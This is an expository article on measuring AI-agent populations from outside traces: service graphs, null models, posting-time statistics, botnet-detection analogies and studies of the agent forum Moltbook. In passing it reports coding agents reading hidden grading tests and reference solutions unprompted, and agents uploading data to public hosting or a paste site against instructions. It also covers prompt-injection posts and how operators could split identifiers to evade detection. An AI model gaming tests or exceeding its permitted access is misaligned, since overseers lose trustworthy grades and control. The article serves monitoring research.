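# Monitoring populations of AI agents from the outside: service graphs, timing, shared failures and machine share

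## AI-agent populations and what outsiders can see of them

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes several actions to reach a goal and uses outside tools or services to do so. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and writes back is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. Older automated programs also act without a person at the keyboard, but they follow a set plan, whereas an agent's model picks the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that this lets agents handle more varied conditions but often makes them less reliable and harder to interpret.

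The person or organisation that runs an agent is its operator, and one operator may run thousands. An agent population is all the agents active on a given platform, network or market in a given period, whoever runs them. Usually no one has a list of its members. Outsiders, such as website owners or regulators, have to infer what the population is doing from the traces its agents leave at the places they visit.

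### Why populations need watching as well as single agents

Most safety practice examines one model at a time, which never reveals some facts about a population. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". For example, a hundred agents might each fail on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, about one is down on an average day and the rest keep working. If they all depend on one model and fail only when it does, none fail on ninety-nine days in a hundred and all of them fail on the remaining day. Testing any single agent would show a one per cent failure rate in both cases.

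*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that reduces the safety, reliability or accountability of the system as a whole. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own. Its definition excludes failures that involve no interaction, such as a hundred agents stopping together because they share a model, even though the damage is no smaller.

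The Cooperative AI Foundation's research agenda, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, covers both cases. The foundation seeks work on behaviours, goals and capabilities that no individual agent has but that arise in the network, on failures caused by shared vulnerabilities, and on tools for overseeing networks of agents. A call for proposals is evidence that a funder sees a gap, but not that the dangers have arrived. Part of the gap concerns who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues limit their methods to cases where a single organisation configures and deploys every agent, which nobody does on the open web, and they leave separately governed agents to later work.

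### The records that one trip leaves

Suppose a woman in Oslo tells her agent to book two nights in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent program runs on her laptop and has no model of its own. It sends her instruction and a list of the tools it may use to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models and answers agents' requests over the network. The model's reply names a tool and some search terms. The program runs that search at a flight site, sends the results back to the provider and receives the next step. It repeats this process perhaps thirty times until it has bought a flight and reserved a room. The flight site, the hotel site and the card processor are services, meaning anything an agent reaches over a network to read or to act.

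Each party ends the afternoon with its own record of the same trip. The details would vary with settings and retention rules, but the division would ordinarily look like this:

| Party | What its record holds | What its record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the traveller) | The instruction, the agent's configuration, and the exchange between program and model if the software saves it | The internal state of the model |
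| Inference provider | The customer account, the time and length of each request, and the text for as long as the provider keeps it | Steps the program took without consulting the model, and requests to rival providers |
| Flight site | The network address, time and page of each request, any login, and the booking | The instruction, the model, and the hotel |
| Hotel site | The same for its own pages | The instruction, the model, and the flight |
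| Card processor | Two payments, with amount, merchant and time | Every search that ended without a purchase |

What an observer can learn depends heavily on its vantage point, the place where it records activity: a website, a network, a platform or a public ledger. For example, a card processor can use the card number to link a flight booking to a hotel booking, which neither booking site can do alone.

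These parties hold three kinds of evidence. Model internals are the numbers inside the model as it runs, and if the developer keeps the model private, only the company running it can read them. Transcripts are the text the agent reads and writes while it works, including its requests to tools and any written reasoning, together with accounts that people or other models write about its conduct. Outside traces are what the agent's actions leave behind at services. Transcripts contain much more information than traces, but the operator or the provider holds them, so an observer would need the cooperation of thousands of strangers to collect them for a whole population. A service gets its traces as a matter of course, but they rarely include the reason for an action. For example, the flight site's staff can see that someone searched for Lisbon eleven times but can only guess why.

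### Four measurements, and something to compare them with

Observers can measure four things using only traces visible from outside. A service-interaction graph links agents to the services they use and records the time and volume of each use. Timing measures describe both the gaps between one agent's actions and the moments when many agents act on the same target. Correlated failure means that several agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Machine share is the fraction of a stated resource, such as web requests or electricity, that automated systems use, and AI agents account for only part of that share.

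None of these four measurements means much without a null model, which is a statement of what the data would look like if the agents acted independently. Suppose five agents book hotels on the same evening, and all five use the same one of ten available booking sites. In the crudest null model, each agent chooses independently and every site is equally likely. The other four agents would then match the first with probability (1/10)⁴, or one in 10,000, so the agreement looks very suspicious. But if one of the ten sites takes 80 per cent of all hotel bookings, the chance that five independent agents all use that site is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. A good part of the work in any of the four measurements is determining what independent agents would do.

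Agents may behave alike for four reasons. The first is chance, and the null model estimates how often chance alone would produce the similarity. The second is a common cause, which affects several agents without any contact between them. For example, all five may run on a model that favours the site, or the site may have cut its prices that afternoon. The third is a common operator, such as a travel company that runs all five and has told them where to book. The fourth is communication, as when one agent finds a good rate and posts it where the others will read it. Only direction by a common operator and communication between agents count as coordination, however striking the resemblance that chance or a common cause produces. More than one explanation can hold at once, since a company that runs five agents will quite likely run them all on the same model.

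### Moltbook

Moltbook has given outsiders an unusually open place to try such measurements. It is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts, and people are supposed only to watch. According to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the device of the agent's operator (Moltbook calls operators "owners") and uses models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A security breach took the site offline within days of its opening. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the site was down for about 44 hours and returned on 3 February, when every agent had to log in again. The paper gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start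 of the shutdown, but only the later date is consistent with 44 hours. Meta agreed in March to buy the site.

The parties to the Lisbon trip all have counterparts on Moltbook. The owner keeps the agent's configuration in plain text files, including SOUL.md, which sets out its personality. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that these files stay on private machines and that Moltbook has no access to them. The inference provider handles the calls to the model. Anyone else can get only the forum's public record. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a large copy of that record, made by querying the site's public interface on a fixed schedule without ever posting. Each post in the archive has an author, a submolt, a title and text, a score and a creation time. The text is the agent's own, but the archive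 does not include the instructions and intermediate steps that led to it.

Even this record has gaps, and its coverage is worst during unusual surges in posting. A collector that requests 50 posts every two minutes can gather at most 36,000 a day. That was enough for the median day in March and April, which had 20,421 posts. But on 9 February agents published 371,085, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that they caught fewer than one in ten.

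All four explanations are possible on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (2026) decisively rejects a null model of independent activity at a steady average rate, based on the gaps between actions, but that result does not establish what is happening instead. One common cause may be timing. OpenClaw agents check the site on a timer, typically every four hours or more by Li's account, so two agents with the same setting may be active at similar times without ever interacting. Agents may also share a model, but outsiders cannot check because the archive does not record which model an agent uses. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) treats this as a basic constraint on its results. Some activity also had common operators. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got round the site's verification of agents and ran high-volume spam campaigns. The forum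 exists for communication, and some posts aim to steer the reader. Gautam and colleagues found 9,247 posts, about one in 280, that matched patterns typical of prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's orders. The figure is rough because they matched the patterns by keyword, and it includes attempts whether or not they worked.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) examines why a minority of agents kept producing varied and distinctive posts while most grew repetitive. The researchers could identify these agents from their posts but could not explain the difference that way, so they found owners through linked accounts on the social network X, interviewed 11 and surveyed 53.

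### What to count

In its first week, Moltbook advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud-security firm Wiz then found that the site had left its whole database publicly accessible, and the table of owners listed about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per owner. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could create millions of agents. It also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

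A single owner may have skewed the average number of agents per owner. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million users. Neowin's *What is Moltbook?* gives a figure of half a million for an unnamed researcher, perhaps Nagli. If the 1.5 million total included a million from one person, everyone else averaged about 30 agents each; with the lower figure, they averaged about 59. The ratio supports Wiz's remark that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" only as a description of registrations. As far as outside collectors could see, most registered accounts never posted, and the owners' table does not show who or what wrote the posts that did appear.

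Counts of only the accounts that act are far smaller, but they vary between studies. For the same twelve days, 28 January to 8 February, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, count 15,083 active accounts and *Behind the Prompt* (2026) counts 46,872. The difference is mostly due to collection, since Price and colleagues worked from about 20,000 posts and the other dataset has roughly 370,000. Price and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Counts over longer periods are closer, with 175,036 agents up to 29 March in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) and 181,585 up to 15 June in Lai and colleagues' data. The site's counter of registrations climbed to about 2.9 million by early June, so the later sign-ups seem to have added very few accounts that ever posted. When Lai and colleagues kept only the agents that ran on a regular schedule and had produced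 at least ten posts or comments, 30,076 remained. An active account is also not necessarily an autonomous agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that its data cannot separate agents acting on their own from agents that people direct or accounts that people operate themselves.

The null model depends on whether the unit is the account or the owner. Suppose that ten accounts praise the same obscure cryptocurrency on one evening, and that each owner has a one in a hundred chance of promoting it that night. If ten owners acted independently, the probability that all ten would promote it is (1/100)¹⁰, which is too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. If one owner runs all ten accounts, the probability is one in a hundred because only one decision was made. Among 17,000 owners, about 170 would make that decision on the same night. An observer often cannot tell from the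 public record which case applies. A list of who follows whom might help, since accounts with the same operator may cluster in it. For the same reason, Gautam and colleagues have left the list out of their published archive while they assess the risk to the owners' privacy.

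## Graphs of which agents use which services

In a graph of the Lisbon trip, the traveller's agent is on the left, the flight site, hotel site and card processor are on the right, and a line joins the agent to each service it used. Adding every other agent in the population, with the services it used, gives a service-interaction graph. The agents and services are its nodes and the lines are its edges. Every edge joins an agent to a service, so no edge joins two agents, however much they have in common.

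An edge needs at least an agent identifier, a service, a time, a volume and an outcome. The trip might leave these records (the details are invented):

| Agent | Service | Time | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-117 | Flight site | 14:02 | 11 searches | Results returned |
| A-117 | Flight site | 14:10 | 1 booking | Accepted |
| A-117 | Hotel site | 14:16 | 4 requests | 3 refused, 1 accepted |
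| A-117 | Card processor | 14:10, 14:17 | 2 payments | Accepted |

The outcome is easy to leave out, but without it an agent that books four hotels looks the same as one turned away by all four. The identifier is the biggest problem, because writing "A-117" in every row assumes that someone has recognised the same agent at three businesses, which usually know it by different logins or only by a network address.

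Network engineers have long kept a similar record. In *BotMiner*, Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008) logged the time and duration of each connection on a university network, the addresses at both ends, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. The log held no content, and a day of it took up 200 megabytes to one gigabyte. It did not record whether a connection succeeded, but one with traffic in only one direction had evidently failed.

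In a message graph, unlike a service graph, both ends of each edge are agents. On Moltbook, an agent that posts in a submolt creates an edge to a service, and an agent that comments on another agent's post creates a message edge. An execution trace is a developer's own log of what a system did at each step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DIG to Heal*, turn such a log into a graph of activations (the times an agent starts work) and events (the messages or tasks that start it). Each event has an edge to the activation it set off, so a developer can follow a failure back to the message that began it. A website's logs contain nothing comparable. Even a full trace may not be enough for an audit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, argue that a record of who interacted with whom cannot show what work remains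 or who is responsible for it, so their method has the application keep a second graph of the tasks.

### Linking agents that share services

An observer who wants to know which agents belong together usually takes a projection of the service graph, which drops the services and links two agents whenever both used the same one. This loses some information, because three agents that all used one service form a triangle, and so do three agents where each pair shared a different service. Recording the number of shared services on each link preserves a little of that information.

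Whether a link means anything depends on how many services two agents would share by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 equally popular services, and agents A and B each used 50 of them. Hold A's list fixed and let B pick 50 services at random without repeats. Each pick has a 50 in 10,000 chance of being on A's list, so the expected overlap is 50 × 50/10,000, or 0.25. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly k services:

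P(k) = C(50, k) × C(9,950, 50 − k) / C(10,000, 50)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The numerator is the number of lists B could pick that contain exactly k of A's services, and the denominator is the number of lists B could pick in total. The two agents share no services 77.8 per cent of the time, one service 19.6 per cent and two services 2.4 per cent. They share five or more about 4.6 times in a million.

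If an investigator already suspected A and B for some other reason, an overlap of five would be strong evidence against independence. But an investigator who searches a population of 100,000 agents for suspicious pairs makes 100,000 × 99,999/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion. About 22,800 pairs would then share five or more services even if no agent had anything to do with any other. Raising the threshold brings this number down quickly:

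| Services shared, at least | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 in a million | 22,800 |
| 6 | 1.5 in 10 million | 770 |
| 7 | 4.3 in a billion | 21 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 in a trillion | 0.01 |

The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. With a tolerance of 5 per cent and 5 billion tests, a pair's probability must be below one in 100 billion, which requires at least nine shared services.

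A strict threshold also discards real connections. Suppose a company runs 100 agents in this population, and each of their 4,950 pairs shares exactly six services. With a threshold of five shared services, all of these pairs are included, but they make up only 18 per cent of the pairs that meet it. Raising the threshold to nine removes all of the company's pairs.

Looking for groups instead of pairs helps, because the 22,800 chance links are scattered across the population and would form only about one triangle (three agents all linked to each other). The company's agents form 161,700 triangles, so they would stand out even at the lower threshold.

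### Popular services

These calculations assume that every service is equally popular, which is as unrealistic here as it was for the hotel-booking sites. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 services are popular ones, such as search engines and code hosts. Each agent uses each of the 20 with probability one half and fills the rest of its list of 50 at random from the other services. Two independent agents would then share five of the popular services on average, and about 61 per cent of all pairs, or some 3 billion, would pass the five-service test.

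Price and colleagues built a graph of Moltbook by treating its submolts as services and linking each agent to every submolt where it had posted at least once. The graph has 10,191 agents, 759 submolts and only 12,039 edges, because 88 per cent of the agents posted in a single submolt. Its projection, which links any two agents that posted in the same submolt, has about 32 million links, or 62 per cent of all possible pairs, mostly because so many agents had posted in the largest submolt, called general. A link in this projection therefore gives almost no information about the two agents it joins.

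One partial remedy is to give less weight to links from large services. Price and colleagues compare three weights for each pair of agents in a submolt where k agents have posted: 1, 1/(k − 1) and 2/(k(k − 1)). With five posters, these are 1, 0.25 and 0.1. With 8,000 posters, which would produce about 32 million pairs, they are 1, 0.000125 and 0.00000003. Price and colleagues chose the second because the third also weakened the signal from agents that shared several submolts.

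BotMiner used a blunter method, ignoring traffic to the 100 most popular websites in the United States and the 100 most popular in the world. Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008) point out in *BotSniffer*, which describes a related system, that an attacker who knows which sites the system ignores can hide by relaying commands through one of them.

Weights reduce the influence of popular services, but an observer needs a degree-preserving null model to judge how surprising an overlap is. This model randomises which agents use which services while keeping each node's degree, or number of edges, the same. A computer picks two edges, such as A's edge to a search engine and B's edge to a tax database, and swaps them so that A uses the database and B uses the search engine. It skips any swap that would duplicate an existing edge. Each agent still uses as many services as before, and each service still has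 as many users. After enough swaps, any overlap between A and B comes only from how active they are and how popular their services are. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of overlaps to compare with the real one.

The chance that an agent uses a particular service is roughly the agent's degree times the service's degree, divided by the total number of edges. In the example with 20 popular services, 100,000 agents have 5 million edges between them, and each popular service has 50,000 users. The formula gives 50 × 50,000/5,000,000, or one half, which is correct because half of the agents use each popular service. For an obscure service with ten users, it gives one in 10,000. The chance that two independent agents both use a given service is therefore one in four for a popular service and one in 100 million for a ten-user service. Sharing five search engines is unremarkable, but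 sharing even one obscure service is worth investigating, as long as the observer accounts for how many obscure services there are to check.

A thousand shuffles cannot establish a probability much below one in a thousand. Testing 5 billion pairs calls for far smaller probabilities, so large populations require approximations. The model also holds each service's popularity fixed, so if 500 agents under one operator make a service popular, that popularity becomes part of the baseline.

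The model also doesn't account for what the agents are trying to do. Two agents that arrange travel will share many sites that the rest of the population seldom visits. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a task determines which resources an agent uses. They ran agents in isolated environments and recorded their system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or contacts a host. They drew each run as a star, with the run at the centre and its commands, files and hosts around it. Their agents attempted each of 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, repeated runs of one task resembled each other more than the runs in a set that included another task. Two agents that had never been in contact would look alike if their owners had asked for the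 same thing. A fairer shuffle would swap edges only among agents doing similar work, but an outsider often has to guess what that work is.

### Changes worth investigating

A new hub, a service that suddenly acquires many users, could be a control server, a place where agents exchange messages or simply a popular new product. A degree-preserving shuffle keeps each service's number of users, so detecting a new hub requires comparing the population with itself at an earlier date. On Moltbook, a submolt about the dollar-backed cryptocurrency USDC attracted no recorded comments on a typical day before 4 February. Over the following days, its median share was 3.2 per cent of daily comments. Price and colleagues link the change to a public hackathon whose entries began to appear there at about that time. Anyone could have found this explanation by reading the posts.

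A dense cluster of agents that use the same few services could be one operator's fleet. When Price and colleagues examined the 100 most strongly connected agents on Moltbook, they found 14 accounts that nearly all had links to one another. All 14 promoted the cryptocurrency Nano (XNO) and had names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. One promoter may run them all, or several enthusiasts may have made similar agents, and the graph looks the same either way. The choice of filter also affects which clusters appear. The 100 most connected agents fell into five groups, but when the researchers removed every submolt with more than 100 posters from the full graph, the remaining 804 agents formed 99 groups. A cluster that appears under several reasonable filters is better evidence than one that appears under only one.

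Agents sometimes begin to use a kind of service or access that they did not use before. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports a case of this in teams of coding agents. The study recorded 1,902 runs with one to sixteen agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. A hidden set of tests graded each team's code. No prompt told the agents to look for the tests, but agents read them and the reference solution. In 244 further runs, placeholder files replaced the tests, and agents still tried to reach the tests about four-fifths of the time. This behavior shows up in a record of file access but not in a team's grade.

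Agents can also coordinate through a storage service. Destefanis and Aste represented each file as a node, each write as an edge from an agent to a file, and each read as an edge from a file to an agent. This graph can show that one agent left a specification in a file for several others to read, while a graph of direct messages would show no contact between them. Agents may have good reason to work this way. On a task that otherwise required many messages, teams of eight that had to coordinate through files produced about 42 per cent fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model writes. The same rule added overhead on a task where agents already coordinated mostly through files.

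Agents have used public storage in this way outside a planned experiment. Bühler and colleagues describe a case disclosed by OpenAI in which several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had been told to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. In another disclosed case, an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without permission because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. Only the spreadsheet case involved agents passing something to each other, and an observer who saw only the uploads would need to know who downloaded the files to tell the two cases apart.

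A team's structure may also differ greatly from its operator's plan. Destefanis and Aste found that naming one agent the coordinator did not make it a communication hub, and that the task had more effect on the team's structure. Teams formed a dense network when each agent held part of one specification, but in a chain of sixteen steps with one agent per step, an agent exchanged direct messages with only 0.28 others on average. For one of the two main tasks, the researchers collected data from the same set-up twice and got incompatible estimates of how messaging grew with team size. An observer who treats one day's graph as the baseline may therefore raise an alarm over ordinary variation.

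### Evidence from botnet detection

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers, or bots, under one controller. People who hunt botnets were using shared services as evidence long before AI agents existed. In the simplest design, all the bots get their orders from one server, which makes them neighbours in a service graph. The innocent users of any chat server or website are also neighbours, so BotSniffer and BotMiner required a second kind of evidence before they raised an alarm.

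BotSniffer groups computers that contact the same server. In each time window when any of them scans the network, sends spam or reports back to the server, it checks whether a large part of the group, for example half, does so too. One such crowd is weak evidence of a botnet, so the system keeps a running score. It adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) for each crowd and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), a negative number, when only a few computers respond. Here θ₁ is the probability of a crowd if the group is a botnet and θ₀ is the probability if it is not.

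Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Each crowd then adds 2.2 points and each sparse response subtracts 2.2. The designers aimed for 0.5 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent missed botnets, which puts the alarm at 5.3 points and the all-clear at −4.6, so three crowds in a row raise the alarm and three sparse responses in a row clear the group. The calculation assumes that successive crowds are independent, which is doubtful when a single event, such as a software update, keeps a whole office busy all morning.

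Gu and colleagues tested BotSniffer on eight botnet recordings, and it detected all eight. Five of these came from bots that the researchers had modified or written and run in their own laboratory, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence. On ordinary chat traffic, the system wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers. All 11 errors came from an extra test that examines messages to a single computer, and none came from the group test.

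BotMiner removed the requirement that all bots contact the same server. It groups computers whose connections are similar in frequency, number of packets, packet size and data rate. Separately, it groups computers by suspicious activities such as scanning or spamming. A computer is treated as more suspicious if it belongs to both kinds of group, or to groups for two different suspicious activities. Over ten days on a university network that its designers presumed to be clean, BotMiner wrongly flagged between zero and nine computers a day, about 1 per cent at worst. Its monitors logged between 1,671 and 8,270 suspicious activities a day, almost none of which led to an alarm.

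Both systems rely on bots behaving alike because they run the same program. This assumption fits AI agents poorly. Two agents with one operator may take different routes to the same goal because a model chooses each step, while thousands of agents with separate owners can look just like a botnet. In one common botnet design, each bot regularly downloads a file of commands from a web server and carries them out. *Form Without Function* reports that Moltbook's agents regularly download a file called heartbeat.md from the site and follow its checklist. BotSniffer would put all of them in one group, and a burst of posts after a change to the checklist would look like a crowd following an order. In a sense the agents are following an order, since a single party wrote the instructions, but their owners chose to install the instructions and can read them. A service graph does not record the consent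 and absence of harm that distinguish this arrangement from a botnet.

### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Researchers have also built message graphs of Moltbook from its public comments. A common measure is reciprocity, the share of edges that have a matching edge in the opposite direction. Li drew an edge from each commenter to the author of the post and got a graph with 22,620 nodes and 68,207 edges. In 371 pairs, each agent had commented on the other's posts, so 742 edges, or 1.09 per cent, were reciprocated. Price and colleagues found a reciprocity of 1.0 per cent among 14,067 agents.

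Other studies of the same site report much higher figures. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found 19.7 per cent among 5,981 agents and 70,145 edges, and *Form Without Function* reports 3.3 per cent over 40 days. Holtz covered only the first three and a half days. He also drew an edge when an agent replied to a comment, whereas Li and Price and colleagues counted only comments on posts. But only 6.5 per cent of the comments in his data received a reply, so the broader definition probably explains only part of the difference.

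Missing data also lower measured reciprocity, because an edge counts as reciprocated only if the collector has caught both directions. If a collector catches each edge with probability q, the reciprocity it measures is about q times the true value. Price and colleagues could get no more than 100 comments per post, and 39 per cent of the comments in Li's data had no author's name. Such losses matter, but a collector would have to miss about 94 per cent of edges at random to reduce measured reciprocity from 19.7 to 1.1 per cent. The population may have changed from a small early community to many brief visitors, though these figures are not enough to confirm that.

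Li describes reciprocity on Moltbook as 23 times lower than in typical human social networks, based on a human range of 20 to 30 per cent. Holtz's figure for Moltbook is just below that range. He compares it with a higher human range, 30 to 70 per cent for some networks, and considers the agents unusually one-sided.

Low reciprocity is weak evidence for or against coordination. Agents that follow one operator don't need to answer each other, and a controller can send orders without receiving replies. Holtz found that the median agent had received replies from six others but had replied to only one, while a few agents did much of the replying. Independent agents reacting to whatever appeared in their feed could produce this pattern. He also found that a chain of about three replies connected the average pair of agents, but he warns that many networks with no social exchange have chains this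 short.

### Payments on public ledgers

A public ledger, such as the one behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is nearly a ready-made graph. Anyone can read the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of each simple transfer, but it is difficult to know which addresses belong to agents. *Form Without Function* found 12,470 distinct Ethereum addresses in Moltbook's content and confirmed that 3,529 of them, or 28 per cent, had a transaction history.

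That is a list of possible nodes, and a payment graph would also need the transfers between them. An address in a post may belong to the agent's owner, to a business the agent is describing or to a spammer who hopes other agents will send money. Holtz found one appeal to send cryptocurrency repeated on a large scale. If ten accounts ask for payment to the same address, there is good reason to suspect a common operator, though an agent may also copy an address from someone else's post. A transfer between two addresses does not prove that two parties exist, since one person can hold both.

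### Misleading identifiers and shared services

The method works best against operators who are not trying to hide, because an operator with many identifiers can avoid detection by dividing up its work. If it uses 50 services and a different agent identifier for each, no two identifiers share a service, so the projection shows no links between them. If it instead uses each of ten identifiers on all 50 services, they form an obvious cluster.

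A raw count of shared posts can mislead even when accounts do seem to belong together, as with four accounts on Moltbook. Li found that the four wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those in the main dataset, and concluded that one person controlled them all. At least two of the accounts had commented on the same post in 877 cases. The two busiest wrote 46,074 and 40,219 comments, and the full dataset has 226,938 posts. If each had placed every comment on a different post at random, these two alone would have shared about 8,200 posts. They may have commented several times on each post, which would lower that figure, but the count of 877 is still weak evidence by itself. The text of the comments was not evidence of a link either, since it was more varied than that of a typical account. The timing is better evidence, because the median gap between the accounts' comments on a shared post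 was 12 seconds.

The opposite problem arises when many users share one identifier, as when a company sends all its agents' traffic through one network address. Suppose 200 agents share an address and each uses 50 of the 10,000 equally popular services. Together they would use about 6,330 services, and the address would share about 32 of them with any ordinary agent. The five-service rule would therefore link the address to practically every other agent. The hypergeometric test avoids this mistake because it accounts for the length of each list, but it cannot separate the 200 agents or detect that two of them are working together.

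Missing names can create a false agent. Price and colleagues excluded 16 posts with no identifiable author, which had received just over 2 million upvotes in total, because treating "unknown" as one agent would have created a very popular agent that did not exist. Identifiers that operators sign cryptographically would reduce such confusion, but an operator could still hold many of them.

A service graph can also link agents that cannot read each other's data. For example, two competing companies may keep their agents' files in separate private folders with the same storage provider. To distinguish this from a real exchange, an observer needs a separate node for each file and a record of who wrote it and who read it, as in the coding-team study. For private files, only the storage provider is likely to have those records. Even when one agent writes a file and another later reads it, this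 is weak evidence of an exchange if the file is a popular software package that thousands of agents download every day. The evidence is much stronger if the file was created a few minutes before it was read and only two or three agents besides its creator have ever opened it.

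## The timing of a single agent's actions

The times in a service graph show how an agent spaces out its actions. If an agent posts at noon, 4 p.m., 8 p.m., midnight and 4 a.m., a timer probably sets it off. If it posts at noon, 12:10, 12:30, 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., something else may be involved, such as a person telling it when to post. The gap between posts averages four hours in both cases, so the average isn't enough to distinguish them.

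The coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between actions divided by their mean, can distinguish the two agents. The first agent's gaps are all four hours, so its CoV is 0. The second agent's gaps are 10 minutes, 20 minutes, 7.5 hours and 8 hours, with a standard deviation of 3.75 hours and a CoV of 0.94. Because the CoV is a ratio, an agent that follows the same pattern at ten times the speed has the same CoV.

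An agent whose actions follow a Poisson process is equally likely to act in any minute, however long it has already waited. The standard deviation of the gaps between its actions equals their mean, so the CoV is 1, which is the reference value for random timing. Bursts of activity separated by long silences raise the CoV above 1.

The CoV does not show when in the day an agent acts, so observers also use a daily activity profile, the share of the agent's actions in each of the 24 hours.

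### Li's classification of Moltbook accounts

Li used the CoV to separate Moltbook agents running on their own from those prompted by people. The method relies on the "heartbeat", the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent to check the site. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner can ask for a post at any time. Li took the posts from the site's first fourteen days, discarded gaps of less than a second as duplicate submissions, and ignored comments because agents often comment in reaction to others. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts, or 18 per cent, had the five posts needed for a score.

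| CoV | Li's class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats the 15.3 per cent below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

Li then traces six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, which Li takes as evidence that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous. But only four of the six had a CoV score. Since 84.7 per cent of all scored accounts were at 0.5 or above, four picked at random would all score that high about half the time.

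Li looked for support in the content of the posts, such as promotional language, and in the kind of X account that owned the agent. Neither signal was significantly associated with the CoV classes. Li concludes that the three signals measure different aspects of human involvement, but the result is equally compatible with the CoV not measuring human involvement at all. Li also had no accounts whose true status was known, so the classification depends mainly on a natural experiment, the site's shutdown and restart.

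### Automated agents with irregular gaps

Many agents do not post every time they wake. Suppose an agent wakes at a fixed interval T and posts with probability p, independently each time. The number of intervals until its next post has a geometric distribution, with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. Multiplying both by T gives the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, so T and p cancel out of the ratio:

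CoV = √(1 − p)

The CoV is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts on 30 per cent of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.84, so Li's method would classify it as ambiguous even if nobody had intervened since its owner installed it.

Skipping alone can never push the CoV above 1, but other ordinary habits can. These patterns are all fully automated:

| Pattern | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
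| One post every four hours | 0 | Very regular |
| Wakes every four hours, posts 80% of the time | 0.45 | Regular |
| Wakes every four hours, posts 30% of the time | 0.84 | Mixed |
| One post every four hours for nine days, with one 44-hour interruption | 1.13 | Irregular |
| Three posts a minute apart, every four hours | 1.40 | Irregular |
| One post every half-hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. daily | 2.58 | Very irregular |

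Agent software includes features that would produce such patterns. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of several AI companions that can act without a prompt. In one, called pulse, any activity resets the heartbeat timer, the owner can set quiet hours, and the prompt gives the model the option to rest. Another, called Leon, waits longer before its next suggestion if it judges that the user has turned one down. *Autoreflection* (2026), a reply to Li, lists more mundane causes, such as an owner closing a laptop or running out of credit with an inference provider. It accepts that regular timing can be conclusive evidence of automation, but argues that irregular timing is not conclusive evidence against it.

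Posting is also optional in Moltbook's own routine, which *Form Without Function* describes as a cycle in which an agent wakes, checks the feed, and may comment or post. Li gives a minimum of four hours between checks, whereas *Form Without Function* gives a default of 30 minutes. The site revised its instructions several times, so the two figures may both have been correct at different dates. But Li's autonomous accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, and an agent that checks the site at most six times a day could do that only by posting about twice per check. Two posts in quick succession every four hours would give a CoV close to 1, so many of these accounts must have run on a faster schedule.

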